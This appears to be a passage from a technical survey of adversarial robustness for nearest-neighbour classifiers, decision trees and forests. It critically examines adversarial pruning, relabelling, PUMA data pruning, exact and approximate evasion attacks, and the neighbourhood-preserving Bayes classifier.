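Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to adversaries. Their algorithm has two settings, a confidence margin Δ and a failure probability δ, and four steps:

1. For each training point, average the labels of its k nearest training points, where k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². The local vote is 1 if the average is above 1/2 + Δ and 0 if it is below 1/2 − Δ. Otherwise there is no vote.
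2. Mark the point if its label matches its local vote and every training point within r has the same local vote.
3. Keep all marked points, and as many others as possible while kept points with different labels stay more than 2r apart.
4. Train 1-nearest neighbour on the kept points.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the classifier has a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ at every input x that meets two conditions. First, one label must have probability above 1/2 + Δ throughout a ball of radius r + τ around x and slightly beyond it. Second, there must be enough data within τ of x.

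The proof shows that a marked point with the more likely label almost certainly lies within τ of x. Every kept point with the other label is more than 2r from that marked point, so it is too far away to become the nearest neighbour when x moves slightly.

As the sample grows, Δ and τ can shrink, so the guarantee covers most of the region where the Bayes optimal classifier is robust, as long as the data are dense there. Plain k-nearest neighbours has the same target, but its guarantee requires a k of order √(dn log n), whereas the k in the local vote grows only with log n for a fixed Δ.

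The third step may have no solution, which Wang and colleagues overlook. Suppose two tight clusters with different labels are 1.5r apart, and each contains more than k points. The second step checks only within r of each point, so it marks every point in both clusters. But no set with a separation of more than 2r can contain them all. Checking within 2r would solve this, but the guarantee would then cover only inputs where the Bayes optimal classifier is robust to about 2r.

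The confidence margin Δ also matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues' experiments used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, which gives k = 157 for 2,000 training points. A local vote then requires about 95% agreement. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, very few points have a vote, so the algorithm marks almost no points and becomes ordinary adversarial pruning. A smaller margin needs far more data. At Δ = 0.1, the formula gives k = 3,179, more than the whole sample.

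### Stability and the right target

Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset but rejected the idea because it "has poor stability properties even for large n". They give no proof or example, but Frank's jump example, where label 1 becomes more likely at zero, supports their claim because, at r = 0.2, every boundary between −0.2 and 0.2 has the same astuteness of 0.6.

In a sample, pruning selects whichever of these boundaries happens to keep the most points. As the boundary moves to the right, we keep more points with label 0 and fewer with label 1, and on average the two changes cancel, so the number kept behaves like a random walk. The position of a random walk's maximum follows the arcsine law, so it is most likely to be near one of the ends. The boundary is within 0.04 of either −0.2 or 0.2 in about 41% of large samples, and it does not converge as the sample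 grows.

The confident-point algorithm does settle on one boundary in this example. With Δ = 0.1 and a million examples, k is about 5,000, or 0.5% of the sample. The algorithm marks nearly all label 0 points to the left of −0.2 and label 1 points to the right of 0.2, which keeps the boundary close to zero. Astuteness is still 0.6, but accuracy is 0.75, compared with about 0.70 when pruning puts the boundary near −0.2 or 0.2.

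The instability does not affect the r-consistency of pruning, but it matters if we need high accuracy on unperturbed inputs or predictions that stay the same after retraining.

Yang and colleagues object that protecting confident points pursues the wrong goal, since the Bayes optimal classifier may not be robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri agree and use the oscillating distribution to show how badly that classifier can fail. But this example isn't evidence against the algorithm, because every ball of radius r contains stretches where each label is more likely, so the algorithm marks no points and does the same as adversarial pruning. The guarantee is only a lower bound on robustness, and the algorithm can do better than the Bayes optimal classifier.

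The objection applies when the Bayes optimal classifier is robust in a region too small to be worth protecting. Suppose inputs are uniform on [−0.5, 0.5], with label 0 from −0.15 to 0.15 and label 1 elsewhere, and r = 0.1. The Bayes optimal classifier is robust on label 0 inputs only between −0.05 and 0.05. Protecting these inputs means giving up robustness on all label 1 inputs within 0.1 of either boundary, and there are twice as many of those.

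| Rule, in a large sample | Points kept | Accuracy | Astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect confident points | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Adversarial pruning | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Adversarial pruning deletes every label 0 point, so the resulting classifier always predicts 1 and is r-optimal. Yang and colleagues therefore chose the right target if the goal is astuteness. But if the adversary attacks a random share of inputs, protecting confident points gives fewer errors when that share is below 75%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the two rules tied on four of nine data sets, and adversarial pruning was more robust on the other five.

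We can combine the rules by giving each marked point a weight of 1.01 and every other point a weight of 1, then keeping the separated subset with the largest total weight. With two classes, standard network-flow algorithms solve this quickly. The result has at most about 1% fewer points than the largest subset, so astuteness on the sample stays close to the maximum. In a large enough sample, the extra weight fixes the boundary near zero in the jump example, but it is too small to keep the label 0 points in the last example. A solution always exists because the weights do not force any point to stay.

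### Relabelling instead of removing

Relabelling a training point instead of deleting it can create new conflicts. In the six-point example, suppose we delete the negatives at 1 and 2.2. The nearest kept point to each is positive, so we might restore both as positives. The point at 1 is then exactly 2r from the negative at 0, so the two conflict.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, relabel the leaves of a decision tree instead of the training points. They train a tree as usual and keep its splits. They then connect each pair of training examples that have different labels and can reach the same leaf under attack. At most one example in each pair can be robustly correct under any labelling of the leaves, because the shared leaf has only one label.

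The next step is to find a smallest vertex cover and set aside the examples in it. Each leaf that a remaining label 0 example can reach predicts 0, and every other leaf predicts 1. All the remaining examples are then classified correctly under any permitted attack, so no other labelling of that tree has higher astuteness on the training data. This method takes polynomial time, whereas trying every labelling of L leaves would take 2^L attempts.

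Any two examples that conflict in adversarial pruning also conflict here, because a point in both balls belongs to some leaf. A wide leaf can also create conflicts between examples that are too far apart to conflict in adversarial pruning. If every leaf near the data is a box at most w wide, two examples that can reach the same leaf are at most 2r + w apart in ℓ∞. Relabelling a sufficiently fine tree therefore gives an r-optimal classifier for the training sample. Ordinary trees usually have much wider leaves where data are sparse, so relabelling them may give lower astuteness than the sample allows.

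Vos and Verwer tested relabelling on ten small tabular data sets, with features scaled to the range 0 to 1 and ℓ∞ radii from 0.005 to 0.1. They used exact attacks, so the scores do not overstate robustness. The table gives averages over the ten sets.

| Model | Astuteness, unchanged | Astuteness, pruned data | Astuteness, relabelled | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
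| Decision tree | 63% | 63% | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Gradient boosting | 56% | 57% | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| Random forest | 61% | 62% | 76% | 89% | 81% |

Gradient boosting adds up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Always predicting the most common class would score 64% on average, more than any of the unchanged or pruned models. Pruning made little difference because many of the data sets had few conflicts at these radii. On six of the ten data sets, the decision tree scored the same with and without pruning. The main problem was that trees placed their splits too close to the training points, which pruning does not prevent.

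Some of the gain from relabelling comes from models ignoring the input. On a data set about whether chemicals biodegrade, all three relabelled models scored about 66% with or without an attack, the same as the share of the most common class. Their accuracy before relabelling was between 82% and 87%. Relabelling may not be able to do better with those trees, but a relabelled forest of trees trained with GROOT, which accounts for attacks when choosing cuts, had an astuteness of 78% on the same data. Relabelling raised the average astuteness of GROOT forests over the ten data sets from 74% to 80%.

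Relabelling cannot fix badly placed cuts. In earlier work, Vos and Verwer chose the cuts and labels together, using general-purpose optimization software to find the tree of a given depth with the highest astuteness on the training data. On most data sets, the software could prove that a tree was optimal only up to a depth of two. In the cases where it could, GROOT trees reached at least 92% of the optimal astuteness, with one exception at about 87%.

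### Data pruning for neural networks

Data pruning for neural networks usually has a different purpose, reducing the compute needed for adversarial training. Networks trained this way keep improving as researchers add artificial images, up to 50 million for CIFAR-10, a thousand times the original training set. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) look for images that the training doesn't need.

One way to rank images is by difficulty, the share of training rounds in which a network misclassifies the image. Dong, Liu and Shang found in 2021 that removing the hardest images made adversarially trained networks more robust but less accurate, and Liu and colleagues found the same that year. Maroto and Frossard repeated the test with a million artificial images added to CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Removing hard images still helped early in training, but by the end it had reduced both accuracy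 and robustness.

| Images removed | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Hardest 12% and easiest 22% | 87.13% | 58.39% |
| PUMA, 22% | 90.65% | 58.42% |

PUMA ranks images by margin, the estimated distance from an image to the decision boundary of an existing robust network. The margin is negative if that network misclassifies the image. PUMA removes the images with the largest margins and uses weaker attacks when training on those with margins below 8/255. It changes images with negative margins to make them easier to classify.

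Most of the improvement in ordinary accuracy comes from adjusting the attacks. Doing this without removing any images raises ordinary accuracy to 89.91%, and removing 22% of the images adds another 0.7 percentage points. Robust accuracy does not improve in either case.

PUMA did worse on a 100-class set of larger photographs. Adjusting the attacks raised ordinary accuracy from 38.3% to 43.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 14.6% to 13.1%. Removing 10% of the images then cut robust accuracy to 7.2%. More than 80% of the images had an estimated margin below 8/255, so most images received weaker attacks.

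These methods don't remove the same points as adversarial pruning, which would delete none of the original CIFAR-10 training images at a radius of 8/255. A hard image is one that a particular network often misclassifies, and it may not be close to any image of another class. PUMA removes images far from the boundary, which adversarial pruning would normally keep.

Maroto and Frossard came closer to the r-optimal classifier in a simplified problem with 200 independent, normally distributed features, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. At r = 0.01, an attack can push an example across the true boundary if its first feature is within 0.01 of zero. Removing easy examples makes these examples a larger share of the training data, which harms learning. When Maroto and Frossard also removed every example within 0.01 of the boundary, the error fell exponentially as the training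 set grew.

This filter keeps only examples on which the r-optimal classifier is robust, and it removes fewer than 1% of examples. Adversarial pruning could not find the removed examples, because two examples are almost never within 0.02 of each other in all 200 features. The filter requires knowing the true boundary, which is unknown for photographs, so PUMA relies on the boundary of an existing network, including that network's mistakes. Maroto and Frossard do not prove that PUMA approaches the r-optimal classifier, and the unchanged robust accuracy is not evidence that it does.

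## What the experiments with pruning show

Yang and colleagues tested adversarial pruning on nine two-class data sets with 1-nearest neighbour, 3-nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. By their measure, pruning made every classifier more robust on every data set. However, some of the largest gains came from classifiers no more accurate than one that always gives the same answer.

### The data and the score

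Four of the data sets are tables about credit applications, breast tumours, diabetes and forest cover. Fourclass and half-moon are artificial sets with two features. The other three are pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reduced by PCA to 25 components. The training sets contain 483 to 13,007 examples each. Yang and colleagues scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1 and measured perturbations in ℓ∞.

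They measured each classifier's accuracy on 200 test examples. They then attacked 100 test examples that the classifier got right and averaged the distances to the adversarial examples they found. The score of a defence compares two such averages:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{average attack distance with the defence}}{\text{average attack distance without it}}.$$

A score of 2 means the adversary has to move inputs twice as far on average. The score does not measure astuteness, which depends on how many inputs are safe at a given radius.

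### The region-based attack

Nearest neighbours and trees have no useful gradients, so the usual attacks on neural networks do not work on them directly. But these classifiers divide the input space into flat-sided regions and give each region a single label. The region-based attack finds the point closest to the input in every region with a different label, then picks the closest of those points.

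In a decision tree, the regions are the boxes covered by its leaves. Suppose an input is at (0.2, 0.5) and two leaves have the other label. The first leaf covers inputs whose first feature is at least 0.6 and whose second is at most 0.4, so reaching it takes changes of 0.4 and 0.1, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. The second covers inputs whose first feature is at least 0.3 and whose second is at least 0.8, so reaching it takes changes of 0.1 and 0.3, a distance of 0.3. The second leaf is closer, so the robustness radius is 0.3.

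For 1-nearest neighbour, the region of a training point v contains every z that is at least as close to v as to any other training point w. With Euclidean distance, the condition ‖z − v‖² ≤ ‖z − w‖² is linear in z, because ‖z‖² appears on both sides and cancels. Linear programming can therefore find the point of the region nearest to a given input in ℓ∞.

If the attack searches every region, the distance it finds equals the robustness radius. Searching them all is practical for 1-nearest neighbour and single trees. For 3-nearest neighbours, there can be a region for every set of three training points, or nearly 300 billion sets for 12,000 points. A forest has a region for every choice of one leaf per tree in which the leaves all overlap. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ choices, although most give empty regions.

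Yang and colleagues therefore searched only 50 regions for 3-nearest neighbours and 100 for forests, starting from the closest training points with a different label. These approximate attacks can miss the nearest adversarial example and so overestimate robustness. On undefended forests, an existing black-box attack found smaller perturbations than the approximate attack on three of the nine data sets and tied with it on a fourth.

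For 1-nearest neighbour, the exact attack found much smaller perturbations than an older attack that moves the input straight towards nearby points of the other class. On the diabetes data, the average distance was 0.035 for the exact attack and 0.074 for the older one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, developed an exact attack for 1-nearest neighbour independently, using Euclidean perturbations. They show that the best perturbation need not lie on a line towards any training point. They also found a way to skip most regions. Suppose a training point u has the same label as the input x, and v has a different label. To get closer to v than to u, the adversary must cross the plane midway between them, which is at distance

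$$\frac{\|x-v\|_2^2-\|x-u\|_2^2}{2\,\|v-u\|_2}$$

from x when this number is positive. If that is further than an adversarial example already found, there is no need to search the region of v.

### What a setting of 0.3 means

Yang and colleagues report results for r = 0.3, which they chose to balance robustness and accuracy, and include results for 0.1 and 0.5 in an appendix. These values cannot be perturbation radii in the sense of the 2r rule, because pruning at a radius of 0.5 would then always leave a single class. But at 0.5, pruning kept 427 of the 490 credit applications, and all four classifiers still had an accuracy above 82%.

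The settings therefore appear to be the distance between classes, which is twice the perturbation radius. *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* gives the separation as r in one place, and the experiments may have used that definition. If so, a setting of 0.3 would correspond to a perturbation radius of 0.15.

This affects the comparison with other defences. Yang and colleagues also used 0.3 for adversarial training and for robust splitting, a defence for trees, but for those methods it limits how far an input can move. If the pruning settings are separations between examples, the other methods were trained against perturbations twice as large as those pruning was set to handle. This could have raised or lowered their scores.

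### Scores at a setting of 0.3

The table gives the scores for three of the classifiers. The confident-point rule, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, protects training points whose neighbours largely agree.

| Data set | 1-NN, adversarial training | 1-NN, confident-point rule | 1-NN, pruning | Tree, robust splitting | Tree, pruning | Forest, robust splitting | Forest, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
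| Credit | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 5.86 | 2.37 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.54 | 1.26 |
| Forest cover | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 2.73 | 4.51 | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 1.53 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Dress or sandal | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 3.03 | 2.06 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 1.23 | 3.04 | 1.92 | 3.59 |
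| Half-moon | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 1.98 | 2.58 | 1.01 | 1.82 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 3.97 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

For 3-nearest neighbours, pruning scored between 1.13 and 3.31.

Adversarial training made both nearest-neighbour classifiers less robust on eight of the nine data sets. In these tests, it attacked each training point once and added the result to the training set with the original label. To see how this can reduce robustness, suppose 1-nearest neighbour has a negative training point at 0 and a positive one at 0.4, so its boundary is at 0.2. Attacking the negative point adds a negative just above 0.2, and attacking the positive point adds a positive just below it. The prediction now changes at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the robustness radius at both original points falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

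Adversarial training did better with trees and forests, scoring below 1 on only three data sets for each. On the credit data, it nearly matched pruning for trees (2.36 versus 2.37) and slightly beat it for forests (1.07 versus 1.04).

The ties between pruning and the confident-point rule would arise if no points were confident enough for the rule to protect. Where the rule scored lower than pruning, it may still have been more accurate, but Yang and colleagues report test accuracy only for undefended and pruned classifiers.

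### Trees and robust splitting

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced robust splitting. An ordinary tree chooses the cut that best separates the training labels. Robust splitting scores each cut as if the adversary had moved the nearby points to whichever side makes the separation worst. It therefore changes how the tree chooses its cuts, which pruning leaves to the ordinary training algorithm.

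For single trees, pruning scored higher on six data sets and lower on the credit data, dress or sandal, and digits 1 and 7. The gap on the digits was large, with pruning scoring 1.32 against 3.97. For forests, pruning scored lower only on the credit and cancer data, but those scores are less certain because the attack was approximate.

On the credit data, pruning also affected the tree's robustness unpredictably. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.3 deleted more points but reduced the average attack distance from 0.194 to 0.166. Raising it again to 0.5 increased the distance to 0.450. Accuracy was 83.5% at all three settings. A cut halfway along a yes-or-no feature gives an attack distance of 0.5, so the last tree probably relied mainly on one such feature.

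Yang and colleagues suggest combining pruning with defences designed for a particular classifier. This seems sensible for trees, because pruning removes conflicts and robust splitting keeps cuts away from the remaining points.

### What pruning costs

The next table shows what happened to 1-nearest neighbour at a setting of 0.3.

| Data set | Training points kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack distance before | Attack distance after |
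|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 93% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 0.151 | 0.249 |
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.137 | 0.193 |
| Forest cover | 71% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 61% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Dress or sandal | 87% | 100% | 98.0% | 0.075 | 0.089 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.090 | 0.278 |
| Half-moon | 57% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0.058 | 0.161 |
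| Digits 1 and 7 | 86% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.070 | 0.097 |

On the credit and cancer data, pruning increased robustness with no apparent loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most on the two artificial sets, and the losses there were larger for other classifiers. The decision tree's accuracy fell from 95% to 67% on half-moon, and the forest's fell from 98% to 66.5% on fourclass.

Much of the loss of accuracy on half-moon was avoidable. At a pruning setting of 0.1, 1-nearest neighbour had an attack distance of 0.151 and an accuracy of 91.5%. Raising the setting to 0.3 increased the distance by only 0.01 and lowered the accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The result at 0.1 is the clearest success for pruning in the experiments, but it is not in the main comparison, which uses 0.3 for every data set.

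Elsewhere, a setting of 0.1 had very little effect. Across all four classifiers, the score was below 1 in 8 of the 36 cases, and the lowest was 0.92. In three data sets (T-shirt or shirt, fourclass and half-moon), pruning at 0.5 left only one class.

The smaller differences may be noise. The code that Yang and colleagues released reproduces the published numbers from a single random seed. With 200 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and scores close to 1 could easily change with another split of the data.

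### When the score rewards ignoring the input

A constant classifier has no adversarial examples, so its attack distance is infinite. The score can therefore rise without limit as a classifier gets closer to always predicting the same label. Yang and colleagues leave out the score when only one label remains, but they keep it when the classifier is almost constant.

The highest score in the appendix, 10.7, is for 1-nearest neighbour on the diabetes data at a setting of 0.5, where its accuracy is 66.0%. On the same pruned data, 3-nearest neighbours gives every test input the same label and has the same accuracy, so 66.0% must be the share of the more common class in the test set.

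The full data set has 768 people, 500 of them without diabetes. If 132 of those 500 are among the 200 test examples, the other 368 are in the training set. Pruning kept 370 training points, only 2 more than we would keep by deleting everyone with diabetes.

The same problem affects the main results. At a setting of 0.3, pruning kept 379 points and 1-nearest neighbour again had an accuracy of 66.0%. The highest 1-nearest-neighbour score in the main comparison, 4.69, therefore comes from a classifier no more accurate than one that always predicts the same class.

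When the classes overlap heavily, the r-optimal classifier can itself be constant, so this result does not mean that pruning failed. Before pruning, the average attack distance on the diabetes data was 0.035, so at most 23% of the correctly classified inputs could have a robustness radius of 0.15 or more. Astuteness at that radius was therefore at most about 16%, compared with 66% for always predicting the more common class. Pruning moved the classifier in the right direction, but always predicting the more common class, which requires knowing only the class frequencies, would have done as well or better.

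For T-shirts and shirts, the same calculation shows that pruning did not go far enough. The average distance after pruning was 0.075, so at most half of the correctly classified images could withstand a perturbation of 0.15. With an accuracy of 76.5%, astuteness was at most about 38%. A constant classifier would have an astuteness of about 50%, since the two classes are equally common.

Excluding misclassified inputs also inflates the score, but by less. If we count their attack distance as zero instead, the score is multiplied by the ratio of the two accuracies. For 1-nearest neighbour, the score falls from 3.09 to 2.32 on fourclass and from 2.78 to 2.53 on half-moon. All nine scores stay above 1.

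Yang and colleagues also plotted the share of the 100 attacked inputs that the classifier still got right as the perturbation grew. This share is closer to astuteness, but every curve starts at 100% because the classifier got all of those inputs right before the attack. Multiplying each curve by the classifier's accuracy would estimate astuteness, and we could compare that estimate directly with the share of the most common class.

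### Mismatched metrics and image components

These experiments used ℓ∞ distance for pruning, but the nearest-neighbour classifiers used Euclidean distance. The earlier argument that 1-nearest neighbour protects every kept point does not apply here, because it requires the same metric for both.

For example, suppose two kept points with different labels differ by 0.3 in one component and by 0.05 in each of the other 24. They are 0.3 apart in ℓ∞, so the first point should be safe up to 0.15. But if the adversary moves every component by 0.05 towards the second point, the input ends up at a Euclidean distance of 0.25 from both. Any further movement changes the prediction. In general, with d features and an ℓ∞ separation of s, the guaranteed radius is only

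$$\frac{s}{1+\sqrt d}$$

instead of s/2. For d = 25, it is a third as large. This may help explain why the three image data sets have the smallest attack distances after pruning, all below 0.1.

The image results are also weak evidence about robustness to changes in pixels. In the original pixels, the MNIST digits are far enough apart that pruning at 0.3 would remove nothing. After the PCA reduction to 25 components and the rescaling, it removed 14% of the ones and sevens, so the conflicts came from those two steps.

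### Stronger attacks on nearest neighbours

*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) tested the region-based attack on full-size MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, with 2,000 training images and Euclidean perturbations. Against 1-nearest neighbour, the exact version took 30 hours, while the approximate version found perturbations of the same average size in 2 hours.

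Their own attack replaces the hard choice of neighbours with a smooth function, so it can use gradients. It took about 5 minutes. For 1-nearest neighbour its perturbations were about 10% larger than the minimum, but for larger k it beat the approximate region-based attack:

| k | Region-based attack, average distance | Time | Gradient attack, average distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 11 hours | 2.97 | 5 minutes |
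| 5 | 3.25 | 44 hours | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) instead searches outwards from the input. The method starts in the region that contains the input and repeatedly crosses the nearest unexplored side into a neighbouring region. It finds the nearest adversarial example when it first reaches a side that borders a region with a different label. Given enough time, the method is exact for any k, but the experiments used a faster version without that guarantee.

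They tested undefended classifiers on seven data sets, including five from the pruning experiments, and averaged the results over ten random splits. For 3-nearest neighbours, the region-based attack needed Euclidean perturbations 13% larger on fourclass, 65% larger on forest cover and 77% larger on diabetes. The earlier experiments therefore probably overstated the robustness of 3-nearest neighbours.

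The effect on the pruning scores is harder to judge, because both averages in the ratio could be too large. Sitawarin and colleagues found that their attack's advantage over the region-based attack was greatest when the classes were mixed together. Pruning separates the classes, so the region-based attack may have overestimated the undefended classifier's robustness by more than the pruned one's. In that case, the true scores for 3-nearest neighbours would be higher than the published ones. Testing this would require running the newer attack on pruned classifiers.

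### Later work on trees

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) sped up attacks on forests in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. They noticed that most adversarial examples for a given ensemble change the same few features. On two data sets, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their method first searches for changes to the commonly changed features. If that fails, it can run a full search, so it still finds any adversarial example that the full search would. It was 7.7 times faster on average. This speed makes it easier to replace the approximate forest attack in the pruning experiments.

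Robust splitting is no longer the strongest alternative to pruning for decision trees. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared it with two newer methods, TREANT and GROOT, on 14 data sets. Both had higher average accuracy under attack than robust splitting, and improved on ordinary trees by about 21%. On two data sets, ordinary trees did as well as the robust ones. Vos and Verwer later used optimization software to improve on GROOT and TREANT, reaching an average accuracy of 73.5% under attack on eight data sets. They did not compare their method with pruning.

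They tested pruning in their 2023 relabelling experiments, described in the previous section, and found almost no benefit. Those experiments used small radii, so the result is consistent with that of Yang and colleagues, who also found little benefit at their smallest radius, 0.1. For single trees, pruning at that radius changed the score by less than 5% on six of the nine data sets.

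## Whether one radius should apply to every input

The r-optimal classifier and adversarial pruning use the same r for every input. In 2021 Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri objected that no single r suits data whose classes are close together in some places and far apart in others. Other researchers object that the true label can change within r of an input, in which case a classifier that keeps the same prediction makes a mistake.

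### Close classes and distant classes

Suppose the data sit at three points on a line:

| Input | Label | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 45% |
| 5.2 | 1 | 45% |

The objection starts from the premise that the distance between classes varies. Here the gaps are 0.2 and 5.

Its next premise is that a large r lowers accuracy where the classes are close. At r = 1, no classifier can be robustly correct at both 0 and 0.2, so the r-optimal classifier misclassifies the rarer point. It has to predict label 0 everywhere within 1 of the point at 0.2, including at the input 0, so its accuracy is only 90%.

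The last premise is that a small r wastes robustness where the classes are far apart. At r = 0.05 no inputs conflict, and a classifier with boundaries at 0.1 and 5.1 is r-optimal. The input at 5.2 is only 0.1 from the second boundary, but moving that boundary to 2.7 would increase the distance to 2.5.

The premise about accuracy does not hold for every conflict. At r = 0.15, the points at 0 and 0.2 still conflict, but 0 lies outside the ball around 0.2, so an r-optimal classifier can still label the point at 0 correctly. The premise about wasted robustness is true of the definition, under which all r-optimal classifiers are equally good, but not of pruning followed by 1-nearest neighbour. That method puts each boundary midway between kept points, which gives a boundary at 2.7 for both r = 0.05 and r = 1.

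### The neighbourhood-preserving classifier

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri propose a different target, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier. On the support of the data, it predicts the same label as the Bayes optimal classifier. Elsewhere, it predicts the label of the nearest point in the support. A point is in the support if every ball centred on it has positive probability. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) independently defined nearly the same classifier.

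Each supported input x also gets its own robust region in place of a ball:

$$V_x=\{x' : d(x,x')<d(x',O_x)\}.$$

Here O_x is the set of supported points where the Bayes optimal classifier predicts the other label or the two labels are equally likely. If the nearest point of O_x is at distance D, then V_x contains every point less than D/2 from x.

The classifier never changes its prediction inside V_x, so its astuteness on these regions equals the Bayes optimal accuracy. The table uses ordinary balls to compare this classifier with two r-optimal classifiers on the three-point data.

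| Classifier | Boundaries | Accuracy | Astuteness at r = 0.05 | Astuteness at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the optima for r = 0.05 | 0.1 and 5.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Optimal for r = 1 | 2.7 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Neighbourhood-preserving | 0.1 and 2.7 | 100% | 100% | 45% |

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also state that no equally accurate classifier is strictly more robust everywhere than the neighbourhood-preserving classifier. This is true when robustness is measured by radius. If s is the distance between the two closest supported points with different labels, no classifier that labels both correctly can give both a robustness radius above s/2, since their midpoint would need two labels. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier gives each exactly s/2. However, their theorem allows regions of any shape, and in that form it is false, because we can often enlarge every region by adding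 a distant area with the same label.

This guarantee is weak, since the classifier with boundaries at 0.1 and 5.1 also meets it, because the closest pair is 0 and 0.2. We can improve on the neighbourhood-preserving classifier by moving its boundary from 2.7 to 0.31. The robustness radius at 5.2 rises from 2.5 to 4.89, while the other two stay at 0.1. The input at 0.2 loses protection only on its right, which was little use against an adversary who could move it left across the boundary at 0.1.

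### Convergence without pruning

k-nearest neighbours converges to this classifier without pruning if k/n tends to zero and k grows faster than log n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define convergence on slightly shrunken regions, where x′ must be closer to x than to O_x by a factor κ below 1. Convergence means that, for every such κ, astuteness on the shrunken regions approaches the Bayes optimal accuracy.

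Pruning is unnecessary because, as in Wang and colleagues' guarantee, the adversary cannot reach any group of neighbours with a misleading majority when k is large enough. If k grows faster than log n, the probability that a given group has a misleading majority falls faster than any power of n wherever one label is clearly more likely. The number of different groups that balls can enclose grows only as a power of n, so eventually all of them have reliable majorities.

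When k is only proportional to log n, this can fail. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove it for inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], with label 1 having probability x at input x. Suppose k is 10 times the natural logarithm of n, and consider inputs between 0.39 and 0.41, where the correct prediction is 0:

| Training points | k | Chance that a group misleads | Separate groups | Expected misleading groups |
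|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 138 | about 1% | about 145 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 billion | 207 | about 0.2% | about 97,000 | over 150 |

A larger multiple of log n makes failures rarer at 0.4, but they persist at values closer to 1/2. Accuracy still approaches the Bayes optimum because misleading groups cover a shrinking share of inputs. However, an adversary can cause an error if even one of these groups lies within the perturbation radius.

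The required k is far smaller than Wang and colleagues' √(dn log n). However, the result does not include a rate, so we cannot determine from it how large a sample must be.

Kernel rules converge too if the kernel decays quickly and the bandwidth shrinks slowly. For a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth must shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n), which is still 0.27 at a million points. Histograms can fail because some of their cells are empty, which is also why they fail on separated classes.

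Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested an exponential kernel on overlapping circles with 20% label noise. Its astuteness approached the optimal 0.8 for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, though more slowly for larger κ. Each estimate used only three trials of 20 test points.

### Data that fill the space

If the support covers the whole space, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is the Bayes optimal classifier, because there are no points outside the support to extend it to. In the example where label 1 has probability x, this classifier changes its label at 1/2. The region around an input at 0.49 extends only to 0.495 toward 1/2, and the regions shrink to zero width as inputs approach 1/2.

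The oscillating distribution is a harsher test because, at r = 0.1, its Bayes optimal label changes every 0.025. An input halfway between two changes therefore has a region that extends only 0.00625 in each direction. Astuteness on these regions is 0.82, the full Bayes accuracy, but astuteness at radius 0.1 is 0. The classifier avoids a trade-off between accuracy and robustness here only because robustness is measured on regions that shrink to fit the data.

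The support also doesn't reflect how common a point is. Suppose we add inputs at 5.1 with label 0 to the three-point data, so that they make up one in a million inputs. The robustness radius at 5.2 falls from 2.5 to 0.05, which affects 45% of the data. The optimal classifier for r = 1 would misclassify the new inputs instead, lowering astuteness by 0.0001 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether another target could balance accuracy and robustness better for all distributions.

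### When the true label changes inside the ball

Astuteness uses the original input's label, so a classifier scores higher for keeping its prediction even if a person would label the altered input differently. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this failure excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

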